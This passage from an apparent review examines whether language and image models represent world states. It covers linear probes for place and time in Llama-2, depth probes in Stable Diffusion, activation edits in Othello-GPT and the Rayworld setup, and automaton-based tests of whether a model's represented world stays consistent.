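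Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test with their rank-based measure, on which lower is better and guessing would give 50%. In the largest Llama-2 model, leaving out each country in turn raised the score from about 7% to 16%. The score rose from 12% to 19% for US states and from 26% to 43% for the boroughs of New York City. The probe tended to place the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They called this weak evidence that the model had learned real spatial features and that the probe had memorised how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

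They also acknowledged that a hierarchy of categories could produce the same result. If the network marks places as South American or Spanish-speaking, a probe trained without Paraguay can still put Paraguay near its neighbours. Barenholtz tested the next level of the hierarchy by leaving out whole continents, and every source of predictions did worse than always guessing the average location of the places tested. For the smaller Llama-2 model, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were left out, half of the longitudes predicted from that model for places there were off by more than 150°.

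This test may be too hard, because the Americas lie far outside the range of longitudes on which the probe trained. Researchers could run a fairer control by moving each country, along with the places in it, to a random spot on the map and training the probe on the scrambled map. The probe should score about as well as on the real map if it relies on country membership, and much worse if it relies on geography. A high score would show only that the original result did not require a map inside the network, since the network could contain both a map and country labels.

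Dates are less suited to this kind of analysis. Barenholtz found that the century in which a person died explains almost all the variation in year of death, but knowing the century already narrows the year to a 100-year range. Llama-2's median error was 84 years, so we would not expect it to order people within a century.

### Why word statistics have the shape of a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, developed a theory of why word vectors contain maps and timelines at all. They started from an assumption about text, that how often two places or two dates appear together depends on the distance between them and not on where they are. If P(i) is the frequency of word i and P(i, j) is how often words i and j appear near each other, the assumption is

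P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j)

Here C is a function that gets smaller as the distance grows. The vectors produced by common embedding methods have a known relation to these frequencies. If they have enough dimensions, multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results gives approximately

log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] = log C(distance between i and j)

The vectors therefore have to be arranged so that this product depends only on distance. For the months of the year, placing the vectors on a circle does this. If month m has the vector (cos 30m°, sin 30m°), the product for two months is cos(30d°), where d is the number of months between them. This is 0.87 for January and February, 0 for January and April, and −1 for January and July. February and March also get 0.87, as the assumption requires.

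A circle is the simplest solution, and the full vectors add faster waves that go around twice a year, three times a year and so on. Historical years form an open curve because they don't repeat, and places on a map produce waves in two dimensions. The slowest waves vary most between words, so they dominate the vectors. Karkada and colleagues calculated the main patterns for the 48 contiguous US states using only the distances between the states' centres. Word vectors and language model activations showed similar patterns.

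The theory also explains why linear probes work. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so a probe can combine them into a latitude or a year. For a map, the theory's limit on the squared error falls roughly as 1/√r, where r is the number of waves the probe can use, so four times as many waves would halve the limit. Gurnee and Tegmark had found that probes using only the few directions along which activations varied most could put places in roughly the right order, but needed more directions to get the coordinates right. One would expect this if the slow waves come first.

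It also suggests another reason why the probe fails on continents left out of its training. A sum of waves can follow a straight line over the range where the probe was trained and go badly wrong beyond it. The probe could therefore fail to extend to the Americas even if the network has a smooth map of the whole world, as long as the network stores that map as waves.

When Karkada and colleagues deleted all the counts of months appearing near other months, the months' vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" link the months indirectly. Karkada and colleagues model this by supposing that a hidden variable, the time of year, affects how often many words occur.

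The contrast between surface statistics and a model of the world is less clear when the statistics themselves contain a map. The word counts have the shape of a map because people write about places that really are near or far from one another. A network that learned only these statistics would therefore also learn a rough map. Finding that map in its activations would be poor evidence that the network had learned anything more than the statistics, but it would still have a map.

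The proofs apply to word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. Language models can use the surrounding words, for example to tell that "May" is a month. The agreement between the theory and these models' activations suggests that simple word statistics remain important in larger models, but the theory doesn't yet cover how those models use context.

### What Llama-2 adds

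The smaller Llama-2 model's advantage over static vectors is too large to be due to chance. It beats averaged GloVe vectors by 0.28 to 0.41 in R² and article vectors by about 0.11, and its median error is less than a third of the article vectors' error.

Article vectors also have an advantage because whoever looks one up has already identified the place. Choosing the vector for Birmingham, Alabama, rules out the city in England, whereas Llama-2 has to identify the place from the tokens. Its input embeddings, averaged over all the tokens in a name, gave an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both at the best layer tested. Much of what the probe reads therefore counts as learned under the definition's first condition. But the model may have learned to recognise the place and recall what people write about it, which is the kind of information an article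 vector holds. The article vectors also come from Wikipedia, which supplied the list of places, so they are better treated as proof that fixed associations can predict location this well than as a fair competitor.

The weak ordering within countries is also less damaging than it first appears. An error of 758 km is wider than many countries, so a blurred map with no country labels would also order places poorly within them. The worldwide probe is trained to reduce squared error, almost all of which lies between countries, so using local detail would improve its fit very little. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear function of country membership could predict, then trained a new probe on the rest. The correlations within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. When what static vectors could predict was also removed,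 they were still 0.46 and 0.39.

Gurnee and Tegmark's separate probe for places in the United States supports the same conclusion, reaching an R² of 0.80 in the smaller model even though every place was in the same country. Barenholtz did not reanalyse those data, and knowing the state might explain much of that score, just as knowing the country explains much of the worldwide probe's score. Even so, the model clearly has more information about where places are within a large country than the worldwide probe uses.

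The largest model that Barenholtz tested has 7 billion weights, a tenth as many as the one behind Gurnee and Tegmark's best results. Larger models may have finer maps, but the 0.911 for Gurnee and Tegmark's model is still hard to interpret, because predicting locations from the true country alone would score higher.

### The compressed picture and other vision networks

For Stable Diffusion, the equivalent question is whether depth is already easy to read from the compressed, noisy picture that the denoising network receives. Chen and colleagues tested something close to this by passing the partly denoised picture to the VAE and training linear probes on one of its attention layers.

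| Step | Network | Main object, Dice (higher is better) | Depth, RMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 5 | VAE | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| 15 | Denoising network | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 15 | VAE | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The contrast at step 5 is striking but hard to interpret, because the VAE learned to decode clean pictures and was processing a noisy one. Its score of 0.15 is half the best score for an untrained denoising network, so the unfamiliar input could explain much of the failure. Using the denoising network's own estimate of the clean picture would have made the comparison fairer.

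Step 15 is more informative because the picture is clean by then. The VAE's activations gave a fairly good outline of the main object, but their depth error was not much better than the untrained network's best of 0.95. The evidence for learning is therefore much stronger for depth than for the object outline. Colour and sharpness often separate an object from its background, whereas a patch of grey wall looks much the same at two metres as at five.

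The same row is relevant to emergence, because the clean compressed picture is also the system's final output before decoding. If depth were easy to read from that output, the VAE probe should have found it. The test is stricter than the definition requires, since the VAE's layers had already processed the picture before the probe read it.

Ding applies the first condition more directly by probing each model's input. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the input probe had an average error of 28.6° in estimating the viewing angle, compared with 2.1° for the probe of the model's activations, so the network makes the angle much easier to recover.

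Other studies compared image generators with networks that don't generate images. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, used photographs with measured depth, which avoids the problem of estimated labels. They trained a nonlinear probe on several layers at once, because they saw no reason to assume that a network stores depth linearly. DINOv2, which learned to analyse unlabelled images, gave the best depth maps, and Stable Diffusion was a close second. The depth maps from both showed details such as chair legs.

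Probes on CLIP, which was trained to match pictures to captions, produced blurry depth maps that seemed to reflect rough rules such as "floor pixels are close". El Banani and colleagues noticed that CLIP's predictions of which way surfaces faced looked plausible for rooms but were clearly wrong for single objects photographed from many angles. Rooms nearly always have a floor at the bottom and a wall behind, so a probe can do reasonably well on them by learning the usual layout of a room.

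Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, asked yes-or-no questions about pairs of regions in photographs, such as whether one region was further away than the other, whether one object rested on another and whether a shadow belonged to an object. For Stable Diffusion, they added noise to each photograph, averaged the activations over each region and trained a linear classifier on the difference between the two averages. Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 did about equally well and beat CLIP and two other networks on every type of question. Both did worse on whether two surfaces were made of the same material and whether two visible pieces belonged to one partly hidden object.

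These comparisons show that models trained for tasks other than generating pictures can also learn depth. DINOv2 is itself a deep network that may represent scenes, so it doesn't provide a minimal baseline as static word vectors do. CLIP may be the more useful comparison. It is good at recognising what is in a picture, so its poor depth maps suggest that Stable Diffusion's activations contain more than the identity of objects and their usual distance. But CLIP's activations may also lack the exact positions of objects, which would blur the maps even if the activations contained depth information.

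### An average depth map as a baseline

The simplest baseline for images would use only position within the picture. Researchers could average the depth maps of the training pictures and use that average as the prediction for every new picture. It would typically predict that the bottom is near and the top is far. Because this baseline ignores the new picture, it is easier to beat than a word vector, but it would show how much of a probe's score comes from the usual layout of pictures.

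Chen and colleagues did not report this baseline, and no other study of depth in Stable Diffusion appears to have done so. They considered it unlikely that their probes had memorised where objects usually appear, since the pictures varied widely. The probes' shared weights also limit how much they can use location, although the activations could still encode each cell's position. Going by the average errors, the trained network's squared error was about a quarter of the untrained network's. An average depth map would have to achieve a similar reduction to explain the result. That seems unlikely for such varied pictures, but it would take very little work to check.

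As a related control, researchers could shuffle the labels, giving each picture another picture's depth map, and retrain the probe. The new probe could learn typical depths at each location but nothing about the particular scene. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for language models, shuffling the real labels among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

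A closer counterpart to a static word vector would be a fixed vector for each small patch of a picture, based on which patches tend to appear near it. Blue patches with soft edges would have vectors similar to those of other sky patches, and a probe could learn that these patches are far away. Like an averaged word vector, these vectors would ignore how the patches fit together in a particular scene.

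For Stable Diffusion, the equivalent of knowing a place's country would be knowing what each pixel shows. A baseline could label every pixel as floor, wall, person or sky and predict the average depth for that label. If it predicted depth almost as accurately as the probe on the model's activations, the "depth map" might be mostly a record of what is where. The revealing comparisons would then be within a category, such as which of two people is closer, just as for Llama-2 they are between places in the same country.

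Ding's measurement-based network is the closest thing to such a baseline so far, and most of the probes clearly beat it at unfamiliar camera positions. No held-out test of Llama-2's map has produced as strong a result, but Ding's result depended on the shapes used. When Ding replaced the spheres with cylinders, probes on PixArt-α and DINOv2 also failed at unfamiliar camera positions. The visible top of a cylinder changes with the camera's height as well as its direction, so those probes had probably relied on a visual cue that worked only at the camera positions used in training.

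## Changing the represented state and measuring the output

A probe can recover the board state from activations that the network doesn't use to predict moves. Suppose two groups of activations both encode the board, but later layers use only one of them. A probe trained on the unused group would be just as accurate, but editing the board there would not change the predicted moves.

The opening used earlier shows how an intervention works. After Black plays C5 and White plays C6, Black has four legal moves: C7, D6, E3 and F4. A researcher runs Othello-GPT on the first two moves, pauses it after a middle layer and reads the board with a probe, whose output shows a white disc on D5. The researcher then adjusts the activations until the probe's output shows a black disc there and no change on any other square. The remaining layers run on the adjusted activations and produce new predictions.

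With a black disc on D5, Black could no longer play D6, because there would be no white disc to trap between D6 and D4. B7 and F3 would become legal. If the network uses the board, D6 should drop out of its top predictions and B7 and F3 should enter. According to the probe, all three squares are empty before and after the edit, so the later layers have to compute the new legal moves from D5 and the discs around it. Memorization of similar games could not explain a correct answer either, because no legal game leads to this board. White can play C6 only by trapping D5 and turning it white.

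### The causal condition

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add a causal condition to their definition of a world model. As before, z stands for the activations and g(z) for the probe's reading of the world state. Let f be the rest of the network's computation, so that the output is f(z). The world model is causally complete if there is a function φ for which

f(z) = φ(g(z))

In that case the world state alone determines the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that anyone will find a complete world model inside ChatGPT, so they also define a weaker version, which applies to one aspect of the output. If a(y) is that aspect, the condition is

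a(f(z)) = φ(g(z))

One example is a network trained on Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed the unit at zero and positive reviews when they fixed it at one. The unit controls the tone of the review but doesn't determine the next letter. The chosen aspect of the output also has to vary, since any representation would "predict" something that never changes.

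The equations can appear to hold even when the network does not use the representation. If two groups of activations contain the same board, the output will fit the board in both groups for every ordinary input. The two boards differ only after someone edits one of them, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing the equations on activations that ordinary inputs do not produce.

### Edits to Othello boards

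Li and colleagues edited the board using the same error measure they had used to train the probe. During training, they had adjusted the probe's weights to reduce its error. For an edit, they kept the weights fixed, set the desired board as the right answer, and adjusted the activations:

new x = x − α × (gradient of the probe's error with respect to x)

Here α sets the size of each step. They edited only the activations at the latest move, at layer 4 and every later layer. Editing one layer is not enough, because later layers also draw on the unedited activations for earlier moves. In one example, the probe detected the disc's original colour again one layer after the edit, and the change lasted only after they had repeated it at several layers.

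They tested 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. If the edited board allowed ten moves, for example, they compared those with the network's ten most probable moves, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Each illegal move included takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. The table also shows results from Nanda and colleagues, who used a simpler edit.

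| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient steps, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Adding a vector to change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Adding a vector to remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

An average of 0.12 errors means about one wrong move in every 17 positions. The result for unreachable boards is the most persuasive, because the network could not have learned how to continue from them from any training game.

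Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a single addition at each layer:

new x = x + αv

where v is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". This makes it harder to dismiss the result as a side effect of the editing method. Repeated gradient steps through a nonlinear probe can find unusual changes that happen to satisfy the probe, whereas adding a fixed vector leaves much less room for that. They also subtracted the direction for "flipped on the latest move", which reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49. Like Li and colleagues, they had to edit several layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers survives the edit, or that the network compensates for the disruption, as other researchers have observed in language models.

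Both methods edit activations up to the last layers, so the late edits could in principle have changed the output directly, without the network applying any rules to the board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu provide evidence against this in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. For positions with two possible next moves, they edited the activations after one move to represent the board after the other, changing one layer at a time. Edits in the middle layers made the network's scores resemble those for the other board, especially early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect on the predicted moves, even though a probe could still read 99.5% of squares there, so the network had apparently finished using the board by then.

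They found another readable but unused board in a one-layer network. A probe could read roughly 91% of its squares, and even the version with a single attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, but editing the board did not change the predictions as it should have. The only calculation left after that layer is a weighted sum, which cannot check whether one player's discs lie between two of the other's. The readable board must therefore be a by-product of whatever the network does instead. A network with four layers and one attention head did respond to edits.

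### Edits to places and dates

The evidence that language models use their maps is much weaker. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that their probes do not show that Llama-2 uses the locations and dates the probes read, so they searched for individual neurons whose weights resembled the probes' weights. They found some that respond to a place's coordinates or to a date, and report that basic interventions on these neurons confirmed their importance. This supports the claim that the model uses information about space and time. But in Othello, researchers could set the whole board and calculate exactly which moves should follow, and there is no comparable calculation for a language model's text.

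The most direct test so far is in *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023), led by Yida Chen, who also led the Stable Diffusion study. The researchers used two smaller language models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa. They gave GPT-Neo the name of a city and its region, followed by "is located in the country of", and changed the activations for the name halfway through the network.

When Chen, Gan and colleagues moved the location read by the probe closer to the city's true location, the model's accuracy rose by 0.0018, or about one extra correct answer in every 550 cities. Moving it away lowered accuracy by 0.496, to nearly zero. This implies that the model had been right only about half the time, so it had plenty of room to improve, although the researchers suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to its best. A more accurate location seems to have done little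 to help the model name the country.

The large fall is also hard to interpret, because gradient steps can push activations any distance away from a target, and a large enough change in almost any direction will disrupt a network. Chen, Gan and colleagues did not compare this fall with the effect of equally large random changes.

In another experiment, they changed the activations for Tokyo so that the probe placed the city at Buenos Aires. They had also trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. After the change, this classifier gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower ones to Japan, China and South Korea, but its answer was still Japan. The effect was far weaker than that of the Othello edits, and it was measured with the added classifier instead of the model's own predictions.

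Even a completely successful edit might have changed only the city's country. Moving a city within its country would be more revealing. For example, researchers could edit the activations for Lyon so that the probe places it north of Paris, then ask the model which city is farther north.

### Edits to objects and depth in Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues tested edits on Stable Diffusion by generating pictures again from the same prompts and starting noise. They shifted the outline of the main object and adjusted the activations by gradient steps until the probe's output matched the new outline. They edited the attention layers in the second half of the network during the first five of the fifteen denoising steps. For depth, they shifted the entire depth map, extended the values at its edges to fill the gaps, and edited all the self-attention layers during the first three steps. They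 tried five random shifts on each of the 371 test pictures.

The main object in the new pictures overlapped the shifted outline with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. The median depth error was 0.63, compared with 1.02. Editing more steps did not help, and edits made only late in the process did not move the object effectively.

Perfect scores were not possible, because even on unedited pictures the probes scored only about 0.85 for the outline and 0.5 for depth. If those are the best possible scores, the edits closed roughly 60% of the gap to the best score for the outline and 75% for depth. The gradient edits in Othello removed about 96% of the errors. The edits to Stable Diffusion therefore had a clear effect, but it was less complete and much harder to measure precisely.

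### The same estimators on both sides of the test

One difficulty is that TRACER and MiDaS, the networks that supplied the probes' labels, also scored the edited pictures. Suppose the activations found by the depth probe actually control how sharp each region will be, not how far away it is. Editing them to move a wall back would blur the wall, MiDaS would estimate that the blurred wall was farther away, and the edit would appear to have worked. The experiment shows that the activations control something MiDaS responds to, which could be depth or just a cue for it.

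This objection is weak for the main object, because Chen and colleagues show a series of pictures in which a motorbike changes position, and a person can see the movement without TRACER. Depth is harder to judge by eye. Scoring the pictures with a different depth estimator would help only a little, because other estimators probably use many of the same cues. Measuring the geometry directly would be better, for example by comparing the sizes of people at different distances or checking where parallel lines meet. This problem does not arise in Othello, because the rules determine whether a move is legal.

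### Painting with activations

The other objection is that the edits may work more like painting than like changing a representation of the scene. Stable Diffusion's activations are laid out like the picture, so moving an object to the right means making the cells on the right more object-like and those on the left more like background. The network then has to produce an image that fits both the prompt and this rough plan, much as an artist might finish a picture after someone sketched a blob where the object should go.

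In the Othello experiments, researchers edited the represented owner of a disc and measured a different quantity, which empty squares became legal moves. Chen and colleagues edited a depth map and measured the same quantity, the depth map of the resulting image. Their result shows that the activations affect the quantity the probe reads, but it does not test whether the rest of the scene changes as it should. For example, if a lamp moves behind a chair, the chair should hide part of it, and the lamp's shadow and its reflection in the window should move too.

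One experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to testing this. In a few pictures, they added a copy of an object's depth to the map and then moved the copy farther away. In some cases the new object became blurred, although the depth map did not specify any blur. In another case the object became smaller, but they had already shrunk it in the depth map to respect perspective. The blur is also ambiguous, because the probe may have learned to detect depth from blur, so shadows and reflections would be better evidence.

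The denoising process also limits what the edits can show. Activations do not carry over between steps, so after the fifth step the effect of the edit remains only in the partly denoised picture, and the network is completing a picture that already has a different layout. Ban and Wang had also made objects appear in chosen places by copying patches of starting noise, without changing any activations.

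### One architecture in two worlds

Othello-GPT and Stable Diffusion differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why one is easier to edit. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, avoided this problem by training the same eight-layer transformer on several versions of Othello and on a simple visual world. They measured editability, which is how closely a model's output matches what a chosen world state should produce when they set the model's activations to that state.

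Brodjian and colleagues used a visual world called Rayworld, a flat area seen from one point. Two discs move across it in straight lines at constant speed. In the standard version, 128 rays spread out from the viewpoint, and each returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if it hits nothing. A frame is a row of 128 numbers, a one-dimensional picture of a two-dimensional world. Distance has to be inferred from the picture, in which a nearer disc covers more rays and can hide one behind it. The network receives a series of frames and predicts the next one. To edit the world, the researchers moved one disc to a random position without changing its velocity.

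They compared three editing methods. The first makes the smallest change in activations that moves a linear probe's output to the desired state. The second takes 100 gradient steps through a nonlinear probe, much as Li and colleagues did. The third uses an inverse map, a small network trained to predict the activations from the true state, the reverse of what a probe does. To make an edit, they gave it the desired state and replaced the activations at one layer with its output. They did not fit any of the methods to the outputs the edits were supposed to produce.

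The main score considers only the part of the output that should change. Let u be the distance between the edited prediction and what the original world would produce, and e its distance from what the edited world would produce. Then

edit index = (u − e) / (u + e)

A score of +1 means the prediction matches the edited world, and −1 means it still matches the original. Brodjian and colleagues counted a method as successful if it reduced the error over the whole output by at least a quarter and scored at least 0.4, which requires u to be more than twice e. The table shows how well a linear probe could read the state, where 1 is perfect, followed by the edit index for each method.

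| World | State read by linear probe | Smallest change | Gradient steps | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, simpler placement | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello, simpler placement, no flips | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.87 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
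| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.89 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.85 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |

### Simpler games and less editable boards

Every simplification of Othello made the represented board state harder to edit. Under the simpler placement rule, a player can place a disc next to any disc of the same colour. Players still flip discs, but an average of only 0.27 discs per move, compared with 2.2 in the standard game. The two probe-based edits no longer worked, but the edit using the inverse map did.

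Without flips, nothing succeeded on the main test. When discs are never flipped and placement is standard, every game fills the same chequerboard in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. A probe can read this board perfectly, even from an untrained network, because finding the occupied squares is enough. But no training game has a disc of the other colour on a given square, so the network cannot learn what should follow from one, and its failure to respond to such an edit is hardly a defect.

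The version with simpler placement and no flips is more informative, because the legal moves still depend on the colours. In this version, changing one disc always produces an unreachable board, since the number of moves fixes how many discs each player has. Brodjian and colleagues therefore changed two discs of opposite colours at once. On reachable boards, the inverse map scored +0.88, while the edits based on probes still failed.

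Reachability was only part of the explanation. An inverse map fitted only to activations after move 20 could also change a single disc, with a score of +0.86. This map worked after nearby even-numbered moves but failed after odd-numbered ones, when it is the other player's turn. Perhaps the network represents ownership differently on each player's turn, so that a single map fitted to the whole game cannot set it reliably. In standard Othello, one map worked throughout the game, and reachable and unreachable boards were about equally easy to edit.

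### Where the edits work

The inverse map also shows that the same architecture handles the two worlds differently. The table gives the map's edit index at each layer, where layer 0 is the input before any processing.

| Layer | Othello, standard rules | Rayworld, 128 rays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| 1 | −0.20 | +0.06 |
| 2 | −0.03 | +0.29 |
| 3 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| 4 | +0.57 | +0.54 |
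| 5 | +0.81 | +0.57 |
| 6 | +0.39 | +0.59 |
| 7 | +0.22 | +0.58 |
| 8 | +0.16 | +0.55 |

In Othello, only the edits at layers 4 and 5 made the overall prediction more accurate. Brodjian and colleagues think the network gathers information from past moves in the early layers, assembles a board near layers 4 and 5, and uses it to find the legal moves. They checked this by preventing later layers from drawing on earlier positions in the transcript. The network's predictions hardly changed when they did this from layer 7 onwards, but became clearly worse when they did it from layer 5 or earlier. The network had therefore collected what it needed from the game's history by about layer 5, which also explains why writing a board into a later layer has little useful effect.

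Rayworld has no such bottleneck. Brodjian and colleagues applied the network's final calculation to the activations at each layer, as Nanda and colleagues had done with Othello-GPT. A rough version of the next frame appeared by layer 3, and most of the frame by layer 5. The inverse map begins to work well at about the same point, so it probably works by writing a rough version of the next frame into the activations.

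This is a version of the painting objection in a setting where researchers could test it. The inverse map takes the discs' true positions as input but writes something closer to a picture than to a pair of coordinates. Its success shows that someone can control the model using positions, but not that the model itself represents positions separately from the frame.

The inverse map does more than replace the latest frame. When Brodjian and colleagues replaced the last frame in the input with one from the edited world, the score was −0.09. They had to replace three frames to match the inverse map. They also ran the network on the complete history of the edited world and copied its activations into the original run. From the middle layers onwards, this changed the prediction almost perfectly, with a score of up to +0.91. The network can therefore produce the right output from suitable activations,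 but the probes do not show how to produce those activations.

### Discs that probes can locate but not move

The probe-based edits in Rayworld failed even though they worked as designed. After the smallest-change edit, the linear probe decoded the disc's new position perfectly, but the predicted frame hardly changed. The probe used activations that vary with the disc's position, not the ones that control where it appears.

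Making position easier to read did not improve the probe-based edits. In one variant, five viewpoints surrounded the discs and probes read their positions with scores above 0.97, but the edits scored close to zero. The different form of the data did not cause the problem either. Brodjian and colleagues trained another network to treat entire Rayworld frames as tokens, as Othello-GPT treats moves, and got the same pattern.

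Changing the labels helped more. Instead of giving exact positions, the new labels grouped together all positions that light the same rays, and described each disc by how many rays it covers and where they are. With five rays, both probe-based edits succeeded, scoring +0.51 and +0.60, but with eight, only the gradient edit did, scoring +0.46. A uniform grid with the same number of categories also improved the gradient edits, but by less. The appearance labels may work in Rayworld as "mine" and "yours" do in Othello, by describing the world in terms closer to those the network uses. If so, the network is mainly tracking what the discs look like from the viewpoint.

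### Causal states

Brodjian and colleagues explain the difference between the two worlds using causal states, a concept from the mathematics of prediction. A causal state is the least that a system must remember about the past in order to predict the future as well as possible. Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future | x, u) = P(future | x′, u) for every u

where u stands for future inputs that the system receives but does not have to predict, such as the position of a camera. In ordinary Othello, two games that reach the same board with the same player to move allow the same continuations, so the order of the earlier moves no longer matters. When nothing flips under the standard placement rule, the network needs to remember even less. The set of occupied squares is enough, because it already determines the colours.

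Training to predict doesn't reward a network for keeping distinctions that the causal state leaves out. Brodjian and colleagues hypothesise that when the rules are complicated, few shortcuts are simpler than representing the board, so training pushes the network towards representing it. In Rayworld, small differences in a disc's position may never affect any frame, and each frame shows most of what the network needs to predict the next one, so the network can predict well by shifting recent frames and adjusting the result.

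This account predicts that if a network had to prepare for many possible views of the same scene, a record of how it looks from one place would no longer be enough. To test this, Brodjian and colleagues showed each Rayworld frame from a different viewpoint. The network had to process the previous frame before it received the next viewpoint, then draw the new frame using only the activations already computed. With eight rays, the smallest-change edit improved from +0.21 to +0.55 and the gradient edit from −0.07 to +0.42. The improvement disappeared when the network could access the whole history after receiving the viewpoint, as the account predicts.

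The improvement with 128 rays was much smaller, reaching +0.20 and +0.14, so neither edit succeeded by the paper's standard. The experiment supports the idea that withholding the viewpoint encourages a more editable representation, but doesn't show that withholding it is enough in a more detailed world.

### What Othello implies for image generators

These results make it risky to infer much about image generators from Othello. The success of the Othello edits depends on the rules of the game, and the probe-based methods failed after a modest change to those rules. In Rayworld, which more closely resembles a picture of a scene, the probes could read positions but did not show how to change them.

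Gradient edits through a probe did move objects in Stable Diffusion's images, but this is consistent with the Rayworld results. The probe's labels were an outline and a depth map, both laid out like the picture, so they are closer to Rayworld's appearance labels, which made edits easier, than to its exact positions. A closer equivalent of an exact position would be a chair's location in a room, described independently of the camera. The Stable Diffusion edits are also compatible with a network that represents mainly how the scene will look.

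The theory of causal states also gives a reason to expect this. Stable Diffusion has to draw only one view of each scene, so it need not represent much that the view doesn't show. A generator that had to draw the same room from a viewpoint supplied later would be more likely to represent the room itself. However, Brodjian and colleagues studied a transformer of one size and depth, and caution that diffusion models may behave differently. Stable Diffusion also creates a scene from a prompt, whereas the Rayworld network continues one it has received.

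There is some evidence of a similar gap in a diffusion model. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, edited three networks that predict the next frame of a game or control task from the player's actions, one of which, DIAMOND, uses diffusion. They first copied in the activations that the network produces when given the real frame. In the survival game Crafter, this raised DIAMOND's accuracy on the contents of the map by 15.2 percentage points in the edited frame and by an average of 10.8 points over the next eight. They also tried ten methods that calculate an edit without access to the real frame, some based on probes. The largest improvements from any of these were 0.9 and 0.3 points on the same two measures.

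As in Rayworld, suitable activations exist, but the methods for finding them work poorly. Yao and colleagues had only 15 to 36 training events per task, so the methods might work better with more data. Copying activations from the real frame supplies a lot of information about that frame, so its success is not evidence that the network keeps a separate representation of the scene.

Failed edits are therefore weak evidence that an image generator has no representation of a scene. If a probe can read a lamp's position but an edit fails to move the lamp, the probe may have found the wrong activations or used the wrong labels. For a stronger test, researchers could add noise to a picture of a computer-generated scene and edit the generator's representation of the lamp's position in the room while it removes the noise. They could then compare the lamp's shadow in the new picture with the shadow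 calculated from the new position.

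## Testing whether the represented world is consistent

A network may not follow one consistent set of rules, even if researchers can read and edit a board state inside it. A probe's accuracy is an average over single positions, and an edit shows how the network responds to one changed position. Neither method compares two games that reach the same position by different moves. If the network allows the move C7 after one of those games but not after the other, something besides the position is affecting its output.

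Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition for a complete causal world model requires two histories with the same world state to produce the same output. Researchers can therefore look for violations by comparing a network's outputs after different histories that lead to the same state, without examining its internals.

### Same state, same continuations

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a consistency test for worlds that a finite automaton can describe. A finite automaton is a fixed list of states, with rules for which tokens each state allows and which state each token leads to. Othello fits this description, with positions as states and moves as tokens. So does driving around a city, with locations as states and turns as tokens.

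The usual test is whether a model's predicted next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues show that a model can do well on this test while ignoring the game. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always gives every column the same probability makes legal predictions in more than 99% of positions.

A theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode suggests a better test than checking only the next move. In the smallest automaton that describes a world, for any two different states, some sequence of moves is allowed from one but not the other. That sequence may be many moves long, so the next move alone may not reveal the difference.

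In a simple example, a walker starts in room 1 of a row of four rooms, numbered from left to right. The tokens L and R move the walker one room left or right. L is illegal in room 1, and R is illegal in room 4. Rooms 2 and 3 both allow L and R as the next move, but only room 2 allows RR.

Language models give every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens has a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01. For two different states, they list the shortest continuations that the first state allows and the second forbids. They make a similar list for the model, using one history that leads to each state. Two scores compare the lists:

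distinction recall = share of the true list that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second

distinction precision = share of the model's list that the first state really allows and the second really forbids

To measure compression, they choose two histories that lead to the same state, so the true list is empty. The pair scores 1 if the model's list is empty too, and 0 otherwise. They average each score over many pairs.

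A model that accepted both L and R after every history would have perfect compression, because it would treat all histories alike. But it would accept RR in room 3 as well as room 2, so its distinction recall for those rooms would be 0. A second model might track the walker correctly except that it ignores the first L. The histories R and RRL both lead to room 2, but this model accepts RR after R and rejects it after RRL, when its count is one room too high. The pair therefore scores 0 for compression. A next-move test would miss this error, because the model correctly accepts both L and R after either history.

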